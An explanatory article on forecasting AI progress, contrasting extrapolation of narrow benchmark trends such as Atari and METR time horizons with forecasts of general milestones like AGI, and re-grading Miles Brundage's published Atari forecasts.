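# Forecasting AI progress from trends in narrow capabilities rather than general milestones

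## What does it mean to forecast AI from narrow gains?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Forecasters do this in two main ways. Some measure how fast systems improve at particular tasks, such as playing video games, translating text or fixing software bugs, and extrapolate the trends. Others estimate when AI will pass a general milestone, usually matching or surpassing people at nearly everything. The two kinds of forecast often appear in the same document, although they rest on different evidence.

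One example of a narrow forecasting question is "what will the best median Atari score be in a year?" In the 2010s, researchers tested learning programs on several dozen old Atari video games. They rescaled each result so that random play counted as 0% and a professional game tester's score as 100%. The median is the middle score across the games, so one extremely high score has little effect on it. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for programs whose designers had adjusted the settings for each game.

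Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers in 2023 a version of the question "when will AI do every task better than people?" An Atari forecaster can draw a line through published scores, but nobody has such scores for "every task". Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, noted that no metrics existed for progress toward targets of this kind, so forecasters have to use something else, such as expert judgement or a model of how much computing power the job would need. The horizons also differ by decades, since the surveyed researchers, taken together, gave even odds by 2047. The Atari question closes on a set day, when someone looks up the highest score in that year's papers, though even that took some judgement because Brundage had not specified how much computing power a program might use.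 It is much harder to see who would check AI's performance on every task, or how.

### The basic terms

A *narrow capability* is skill at one kind of task, measured separately from other skills. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare systems over time. A *trend forecast* extends past measurements of one or more capabilities into the future. A *milestone forecast* gives a date, or probabilities over a range of dates, for when AI will first meet a stated threshold.

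The threshold can itself be narrow, so a single forecast may be of both kinds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most disputes about AI forecasting concern general thresholds, which have no agreed rating to plot.

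*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is one such threshold. The survey by Grace and colleagues defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less precisely defined. Here it means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it.

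Forecasters often grade themselves with a *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the probability they stated and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens and 70% to an event that does not scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.265. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25, slightly better than this forecaster.

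### Three claims in one argument

People who forecast AI from narrow gains tend to rely on three claims: that the gains can be measured, that they are regular enough to extrapolate, and that together they give some evidence of how capable AI is in general. Each claim needs its own support.

Measurement is the easiest to defend, but a score means little without its conditions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) gives a good example in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system must work out for itself. It scored 62.7% with the tester's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A forecaster who put both kinds of score into one series would see a leap that did not come from a better model. *Modeling Progress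 in AI* (Brundage, 2015) had suggested handling this kind of problem by speaking of several "states of the art" and reporting how much hardware, data and human help went into each.

Gains may be regular in one series and not in another, so regularity has to be checked against the data. Brundage cites research on many technologies in which a simple exponential curve fitted the record surprisingly well, though he adds that finding the right thing to measure is not always easy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues object in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A long smooth record reduces that worry but does not remove it.

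The claim about broad ability is different because it relates many series to something that nobody measures directly. A person may accept that narrow gains are measurable and regular and still reject this claim. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. Nobody could have used a chart of their arithmetic speed, however smooth, to predict when a machine would hold a conversation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a more general version of the point by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without any general capacity to reason.

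Brundage took roughly this mixed position in a February 2016 post, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion. He was a defender of simple extrapolation, and in the post he extended one of AlphaGo's performance curves. But he also wrote that the field had so far mostly shown general approaches for building narrow systems, and that this kind of progress need not mean much progress toward general systems. The Atari score is an example. Researchers copy one program design and train it afresh on each game, so a median of 150% describes a method that produces fifty-odd separate systems, each trained on one game. There may be no single system that plays all the games. His 2015 paper gives a more practical example. If one system is impressive at language and another at perception, that doesn't mean anyone can combine them to do the work of a customer service agent who needs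 both.

There are also reasons not to reject the claim outright. Brundage himself thought general game playing was one of the better available measures of learning across different domains, though a partial one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word of a text only looks like a narrow task, because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world. If he is right, some narrow measures are much better evidence of general ability than others, so a forecaster's choice of measures matters a good deal. The claim ranges from "many narrow gains are some evidence of wider ability" to "enough narrow gains are wider ability", and the weaker version needs much less evidence.

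### Why some forecasters turned to narrow measures

Brundage said he made short-term forecasts to get feedback on their reliability within a reasonable time, and because he expected them to be more reliable than long-term ones. In the research he had reviewed in 2015, short-term technology forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones, and, for AI in particular, forecasts from explicit models did better than intuition. But these findings are about which forecasts come true, and part of the advantage may come from easier questions, such as those about the next year. Brundage acknowledged that a forecaster can also improve a Brier score by adding near-certainties, and he called his own 95% forecast that 2017 would bring no human-level AI a "freebie".

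Forecasters of general milestones have no such feedback. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts, whatever they know about AI systems, necessarily lack a track record on AGI, so nobody can tell how much to trust a stated probability of 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small panel of specialists in AI forecasting to rate research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts got the highest mean score for importance, 4.62, and the panel thought that work fairly feasible, at 3.84. The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be got the lowest feasibility score, 2.13.

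Narrow targets were also attractive because they could be resolved clearly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues adopt the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's criteria for a good target, which should be well defined, objectively and unambiguously checkable, likely to occur soon, and informative to decision-makers. An Atari median does well on all of these but the last, while HLMI does well only on the last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that timelines for such abstract, poorly defined notions are less valuable for that reason.

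People also disagree about what AGI means, and the dispute has become worse as systems have improved. On the release of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". As the AGI Society noted, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser reports that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others. A bet made in 2020 on "AGI by 2026" would now be hard to settle.

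More evidence may not settle whether an AI system has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses a 2023 dispute that began when a team of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent users of certain words, many of them from politics and art, will always disagree about how to apply them, because the words express a judgement as well as a description. "Intelligence" seems to be one of these words. Small changes in wording also change forecasts substantially. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

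Sarma and colleagues find that definitions account for some of the disagreement about AGI dates, but that a substantial part remains when everyone uses the same definition and the same information. People with similar training in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data. Switching to narrow measures avoids the argument over definitions, but those people would still disagree about where the narrow gains lead.

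### The case for asking about general milestones

General milestones describe outcomes people care about, such as machines taking over most paid work, transforming science, or becoming dangerous on a large scale. Hardly anyone cares about the median Atari score for its own sake. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, proposed "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. These definitions are vague, but they concern important outcomes. Forecasters choose narrow measures partly because they are easy to score, but a measure that is easy to score isn't necessarily important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt the value of abstract targets, but they accept that timelines for radically transformative AI matter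 a great deal for work on catastrophic risks.

Forecasters can also define a general milestone more precisely. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this by taking a theory of human cognition that divides intelligence into ten domains and scoring AI systems on each. They put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, which gives milestone forecasters scores to plot. Brundage has also worked on defining general milestones. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, drew up ten substantially different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

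Each of these repairs makes the milestone easier to check but also narrower. A system might pass in ten domains or on ten tasks and still fail at much of what people meant by "everything". Sarma and colleagues see this effect on public forecasting platforms, which have to write criteria that someone can verify. Those criteria set a narrower and easier target than most people's idea of AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. So a milestone forecaster who wants a clear resolution makes some of the same compromises as someone extrapolating Atari scores.

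Defenders of narrow measures also reply that people often care about something narrower than AGI. A system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology long before it matched people overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, without reference to general intelligence. Brundage made a similar argument about jobs in 2015, noting that AI already far exceeded people in some areas. Anyone worried about unemployment needed to anticipate progress below human level, beyond it or unrelated to it, so a single date for "human-level AI" would be of little use to them.

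For purposes like these, a good trend forecast is more useful than a vague milestone. It is less clear how to answer the largest questions, such as whether people will still do any work better than machines. No list of narrow measures is obviously long enough to answer that. Some newer measures, such as the length of task an AI system can complete on its own, are attempts to find a quantity that can be plotted like a game score but is still relevant to paid work.

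## How is a series of past scores turned into a forecast?

Trend extrapolation is probably the most widely used statistical forecasting method, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It is a simple method in which a forecaster plots past results and extends the trend. The forecaster first has to choose a measure, the results to plot, a scale and a type of curve, and each choice can move the forecast by months or years.

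### From published results to points on a chart

All the scores in a series must be measured the same way. A model's score can change with the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, or with the computation it uses for each answer. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), extra computation alone raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 7.8 percentage points relative to the trend across models, without retraining.

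New versions of a benchmark cause similar trouble. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates their *time horizon*, the length of task (in human expert time) that a system completes half the time. When METR revised its set of tasks, seven systems had results on both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that one doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Adding new results to an old chart would therefore make progress appear to speed up even if it hadn't.

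Next, the forecaster has to decide which results to keep. Earlier studies of language models mostly predicted average performance, but Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. Their reason is that the best system determines what people can automate at a given time, and an average would mix it with small, cheap models. This leaves fewer scores to fit. Some record scores are also lucky, so some researchers fit a curve just below the maximum instead.

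The forecaster next chooses a scale. If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, its logarithm rises along a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons for this reason.

### Three curves through the same five points

Suppose the record score on an invented benchmark is 20, 27, 33, 41 and 50% in five successive years. A *linear* fit adds a fixed number of points each year, here 7.4. An *exponential* fit multiplies the score by a fixed factor each year, here 1.25. A *logistic* fit multiplies the odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by a fixed factor each year, here about 1.4, producing an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 100%.

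| Year | Invented score | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 27 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 33 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 41 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| 6 | | 63.8 | 80.1 | 66.2 |
| 8 | | 78.6 | 125.6 | 79.4 |
| 12 | | 108.2 | 308.9 | 93.8 |

Every curve comes within 1.2 points of all five scores, so there is almost no reason in the data to prefer one. Two years after the last score, the forecasts already differ by 16 points. The exponential curve passes 100%, an impossible score, just before year 7. The straight line stays close to the logistic curve until year 8, but it also passes 100% a little before year 11.

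A score with a ceiling needs either a logistic curve or a unit without a ceiling. The two are closely related, because a logistic curve becomes a straight line when the score is converted to the logarithm of its odds, which has no upper limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to convert capped scores into an uncapped capability scale. They also note that the ceiling may be below 100% when a benchmark contains mistakes, and that scores on four-option multiple-choice questions start at about 25% rather than 0%. A logistic fit is least reliable before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

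The unit also affects whether progress seems to be slowing. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds one percentage point but halves the errors. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), halving a model's error rate would take roughly 90 times the training computation under one well-known scaling law (a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, data or computation). The same model may have little left to gain for someone who needs near-perfect accuracy on a fixed test, but a long way to go for someone who cares about each further halving of errors.

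Real data pose the same problem as the invented series. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results, and all four fit the past about equally well. On a log scale, a straight line reaches one-month time horizons in September 2028, a curve that bends upward reaches them in November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches them.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the case for levelling off by fitting a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models. In their fit, growth was fastest in June 2025 and slows from then on. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest, so the fit allows only one more doubling from the June 2025 level. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they warn that the two fits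 are not directly comparable because they measured error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. Squared errors in raw time depend mostly on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their curve as evidence that forecasts of it are fragile.

A unit with no upper limit can still hit a ceiling, because the set of tasks behind it is finite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Uneven corrections like this change the slope of a trend as well as its level.

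### How wide should the error bars be?

When Brundage extended the Atari trends in 2016, he judged the likely range by eye. He later suggested computing error bars with a method from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who had tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. The model works the same way for performance as for cost. If y(t) is the logarithm of performance in year t, then

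y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the *drift*, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. This model is a *random walk with drift*. A positive shock raises the level in all later years, whereas in an ordinary regression a deviation from the line in one year doesn't carry over to the next.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The estimate comes from the last m yearly changes, which require m + 1 data points, and it equals the total change over those years divided by m. There are two sources of error. The shocks of the coming τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is itself off, with a variance of K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies it by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

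error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

A K of 0.3 is typical of the computer hardware in Farmer and Lafond's data (0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives, 0.38 for memory chips). With that K and m = 4, the variance one year ahead is 0.09 × (1 + 1/4) = 0.1125, so the standard deviation is 0.34. Four years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (4 + 16/4) = 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.85. On a logarithmic scale, these standard deviations correspond to factors of about 1.4 and 2.3 in either direction. Half of the four-year variance comes from not knowing the drift.

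The formula is exact only when K is known. A forecaster with five data points has to estimate K from the same four changes, and the paper shows that this increases the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 3 for m = 4. The errors also follow a Student t distribution, which makes large misses more likely than a normal distribution does. At four years, a 95% range grows from a factor of about 5 either way to a factor of about 15. If the drift were 0.5 a year, the central forecast would be a 7.4-fold improvement, with a range from half the present level to 110 times it.

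Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast and slow progress tended to come in runs. Once the model allowed for these runs, its predicted errors matched the actual errors well. At the longer horizons, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

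The method is harder to apply to AI data because record scores arrive at irregular intervals, not once a year. Benchmark scores given as percentages also cannot keep growing exponentially, so the formula is better suited to a time horizon or an uncapped index. Technologies in the sample that improved faster also had larger shocks, which suggests that a fast AI trend should have wide error bars even when its few points happen to lie close to a line.

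### From a trend to a date

A straight trend gives a date for any threshold:

years until threshold = (threshold − present level) / slope

The threshold, the present level and the slope must all be in the unit in which the trend is straight. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models have gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, a threshold 1.65 units above the present level is three years away. It is 2.5 years away at the fast end of the interval and 3.7 at the slow end. Because the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the slope, a slope lower than estimated delays the date more than an equally higher one brings it forward, and the difference grows with the distance.

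In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast dates with intervals that extend further after the central date than before it. They expected agents to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Both central dates depend on how people run the models. With only simple software around the model, their central date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028.

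An error in the threshold moves the forecast date by that error divided by the slope, so a vague threshold does limited harm when the trend is fast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that time horizons double every 4.3 months if growth is exponential. At that rate, raising the threshold from a one-month horizon to a two-month horizon delays the date by only 4.3 months. Uncertainty about the present level has the same effect. *How to game the METR plot* gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are about three and a half doublings apart, or 15 months of progress. Fitting a line through many models, instead of starting the forecast from the newest model alone, reduces this uncertainty.

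### Calendar time or computation?

Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date as a stand-in for the better algorithms and larger training runs that improve scores. Many researchers prefer to put training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale. They can then estimate what score a model trained with, say, ten times as much computation would get. To turn that estimate into a date, the forecaster must also forecast when somebody will train such a model, and allow for algorithms that get more out of the same computation.

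When computation grows at a steady percentage, plotting scores against time or against computation gives nearly the same forecast. If a score rises by b for each tenfold increase in computation, and computation grows tenfold g times a year, the score rises by b × g a year. The forecasts diverge only when computation's growth rate changes. Similarly, in older work on manufacturing costs, some forecasters plot cost against time and others against the total number of units made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

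Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasting methods on six benchmarks and 38 language models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the record scores of later ones. Predicting from the release date gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12.5 percentage points, and predicting from training computation was only slightly better, at 11.9. The best method had an error of 8.2 points. It used the release date to predict a general capability score, calculated from results on many benchmarks, and then used that score to predict the result on the benchmark in question. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts several years ahead would be.

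The larger obstacle to using computation is that companies have stopped publishing how much they use in training. Of the 27 closed models in Costa's sample, 19 have no estimate of training computation, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of all 62 systems have both a computation estimate and a METR time horizon.

### How predictable is a single benchmark?

Researchers who train their own models avoid this problem, since they know how much computation each one used. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fitted a simple formula to smaller training runs, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of computation. It then used the formula to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and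 the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. These errors are small, but the extrapolation was modest and the models shared the same design and training data.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses models from many developers to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of training computation. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a logistic curve meant to lie above 98% of models, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of that target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve more often than intended because developers had learned to get better results from the same computation, so a forecast based on computation alone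 would have been too low. The check covered only levels of computation already in the earlier data. It therefore shows that most of the curves were stable over time, but not how far they can be extended beyond that range.

The most discouraging result comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by plotting scores against each model's error at predicting text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, reversed direction, got worse as models improved, or stayed flat and then jumped. The same task could also behave differently in two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but went up and down in another's.

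Part of the difference between this result and Apple's comes from what each team tried to fit. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, where results are noisiest. That is reasonable for estimating a curve, but as a result their method cannot predict when models will start to succeed at a task they still fail. Finer scoring sometimes reveals gradual progress behind an apparent jump, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), careful scoring reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

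Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, which found that computation predicted the combined score but not the individual task scores. A forecaster interested in one skill therefore has to check that past scores on that skill follow a regular trend, even if the average does.

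## How did forecasts from Atari scores turn out?

Miles Brundage extrapolated a measured trend in Atari scores, published his forecasts in advance and later graded them in public, which is rare in AI forecasting. He first gave a range for the end of 2016, then published a list of forecasts for 2017, each with a probability. Whether several of these forecasts count as correct depends on how researchers run the Atari test.

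### What the scores measure

The benchmark consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. A program receives the screen images and the score, chooses among 3 to 18 joystick actions, and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Researchers normally use the same settings for every game but train a separate copy of the program on each. They treat training one network to play many games as a separate problem. Grace (2020) notes in *Atari early* that 50 of the games were drawn at random from 123 eligible titles, so nobody had picked them for being easy.

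The human tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. The formula for rescaling a program's result is:

human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists the raw scores. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 30.5 and the paper's best program 366. The program therefore scored (366 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,265%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a temple full of traps, the tester earned 4,753 points and the program none, so it scored 0%.

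Across all 57 games, the same program had a mean of 592% and a median of 172%. A few games account for most of the difference. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) calls the mean unreliable because Video Pinball contributed so much to it, and *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) gives the same reason, citing Atlantis. If the Breakout score rose from 1,265% to 5,000%, the mean would rise by 66 points and the median would not change. However, a program could score nothing on 28 of the 57 games and still have a high median.

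Programs also start games in one of two ways. With *no-op starts*, the program does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, and then plays from near the beginning. With *human starts*, it takes over partway through a human expert's game, so it can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Human starts are harder, and the median score for Wang and colleagues' best program was 115% with them, compared with 172% with no-op starts.

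### The forecast for 2016

In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores to date and extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he wrote that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median with no-op starts would be "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of the year. He assumed that the result would fall between the straight line and the curve, and he gave no probability.

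The following January, Brundage judged the forecast "about right", because the results in two DeepMind papers from late 2016 were roughly at the bottom and top of his range. The higher result, a median of 250%, came from UNREAL, a program described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). UNREAL is trained on extra tasks alongside the game score, such as changing as many pixels as possible in one part of the screen, which helps it learn useful features when points are rare. The lower result was probably the 145.6% in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), which was also the source of Brundage's latest mean score.

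Brundage later gave two figures for 2016, about 150% without tuning for each game and about 250% with it. The usual practice was to fix one combination of settings for all the games, but Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random combinations on each game and reported the best performers. The best median without such tuning was actually the 172% of Wang and colleagues, which was already public when Brundage made the forecast. That is still below 190%, so the forecast was too high for results without tuning. The result with tuning was at the very top of the forecast range.

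UNREAL's 250% may also not count, because Brundage specified no-op starts and *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists that score under human starts. It gives UNREAL 331% under no-op starts. If the table is right, the best median with no-op starts was 172% without tuning or 331% with it, both outside Brundage's range. He was right that scores would keep rising quickly, but the forecast is a weak example of precise extrapolation.

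The ambiguity also affected the next forecast. Brundage took the 250% as a sign that median scores were growing exponentially and used that trend to forecast 2017. He later said the 2017 forecast referred to programs that use the same settings for all games, which UNREAL did not do.

### The forecasts for 2017

In January 2017, Brundage published a longer list of forecasts, each with a probability. It covered Atari, other games, speech recognition and *transfer learning*, in which training on one task improves performance on another. A year later he graded the forecasts with help from Marc Bellemare, who co-created the Atari benchmark, and Sebastian Ruder, who worked on transfer learning. The last column below gives each forecast's contribution to the Brier score before averaging.

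| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% | 80% | True (Ape-X, 434%) | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score is 400–500% | 60% | True (Ape-X, 434%) | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |
| A program exceeds 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
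| Mean and median exceed 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D games | 60% | True (165% and 133.5%) | 0.16 |
| "Really impressive" transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition beats people on most benchmarks | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| A top-three bot in the annual StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False (fourth place) | 0.36 |
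| A program matches A3C, a 2016 algorithm, on Atari with 5% of its data | 70% | True (Rainbow) | 0.09 |

Some failures were clearer than others. No program reliably exceeded 120% on Montezuma's Revenge. One run of a 2016 program had done so, but its designers couldn't reproduce the result with other random starting conditions. Speech recognition still had trouble with noise, accents and several people talking at once. On transfer learning, Ruder saw significant progress but no single achievement that most experts would agree on. The StarCraft forecast failed by one place in the tournament, and Brundage admitted that it could be called true as he had worded it.

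Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. His sum has twelve terms, but he graded only eleven forecasts. The extra term, 0.36, appears to come from a forecast that two particular methods would help produce the transfer breakthrough. He had said he would leave this forecast out because the breakthrough didn't happen. Without it, the squared errors add up to 2.32, and dividing by eleven gives 0.21.

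His score was so close to 0.25 partly because most of his probabilities were only 60% or 70%, and such cautious forecasts score badly even when the probabilities are right. If every probability on the list had been exactly correct, the expected score would have been 0.19. The probabilities add up to 7.75, which is how many forecasts he should have expected to come true, and seven did.

The three forecasts of Atari scores average 0.12, and the other eight average 0.25. Brundage likewise concluded that his extrapolations had done better than the forecasts he based on the optimism of a few experts or on how fashionable a research area was. But he used extrapolation in the field he knew best, so it is hard to tell how much the method helped and how much his knowledge did.

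However, eleven forecasts are very few, and some of them overlap. If the StarCraft bot had finished third instead of fourth, the overall score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.19. The three successes that make the trend method look good are closer to one success than to three, because Ape-X alone met all three forecasts. Its median was between 400% and 500%, so it necessarily met the wider forecast of 300% to 500% too, and its mean of 1,696% was within the range of the third forecast (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

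Every forecast that Brundage got wrong overestimated progress. He took this as a reason to be only a little less optimistic, because several of the forecasts had no upper limit and so could be wrong only by being too high.

### How much was computing power?

Ape-X, the program that Horgan and colleagues describe, gets its results largely from the scale of its training. It runs 360 copies of the player at once, each with a different amount of random exploration. The copies send their experiences to a shared memory, and a single learner trains most often on the ones it predicted least accurately. Rainbow, the best program of 2017 on the older scale, combines six earlier improvements to DQN, DeepMind's original Atari program, and runs on one graphics processor.

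Ape-X used 376 processor cores, a graphics processor and 22.8 billion frames of play for each game, or about 12 years at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. Rainbow used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 223%.

When Brundage asked Bellemare for help with the grading, Bellemare accepted Ape-X as the best result available but thought that comparing it with earlier programs mostly measured how much computing power researchers had. He believed all three forecasts of Atari scores would have been false if the programs had used equal computing power. Grading all three as false raises their average squared error from 0.12 to 0.45 and the Brier score for the whole list from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than assigning 50% to every forecast.

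Both gradings are reasonable, depending on the purpose of the forecast. Ape-X should count if the aim is to predict how well the best program will play, since part of the trend is that researchers get more computing power and learn to use it. Bellemare himself saw some merit in making the methods work on large distributed systems. Measuring how fast the algorithms are improving requires comparing programs with similar resources.

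In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that nobody could judge the importance of AlphaGo's first victory without adjusting for hardware, data and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program that he knew of. His Atari forecasts, however, included no such adjustment, and without it they were true as originally stated, as he said in his review.

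Later programs also passed 300% with the older amount of data, 200 million frames a game. In November 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues listed two that had done so, LASER at 431% and their own MuZero Reanalyze at 731%. On that measure, the forecast was at most about two years early. But programs trained on equal data can still use different amounts of computing power, because MuZero plans by simulating 50 possible continuations at each decision, which adds computation without adding frames.

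### Progress after 2017

Medians for later programs come from Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Small differences between medians mean little, since two papers give different medians for the same program, Rainbow (223% and 231%).

| Program | Year | Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
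| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 79% |
| Prioritized dueling network | 2016 | 200 million | 172% |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | 223% |
| Ape-X | 2017 | 22.8 billion | 434% |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 2019 | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 2019 | 200 million | 731% |
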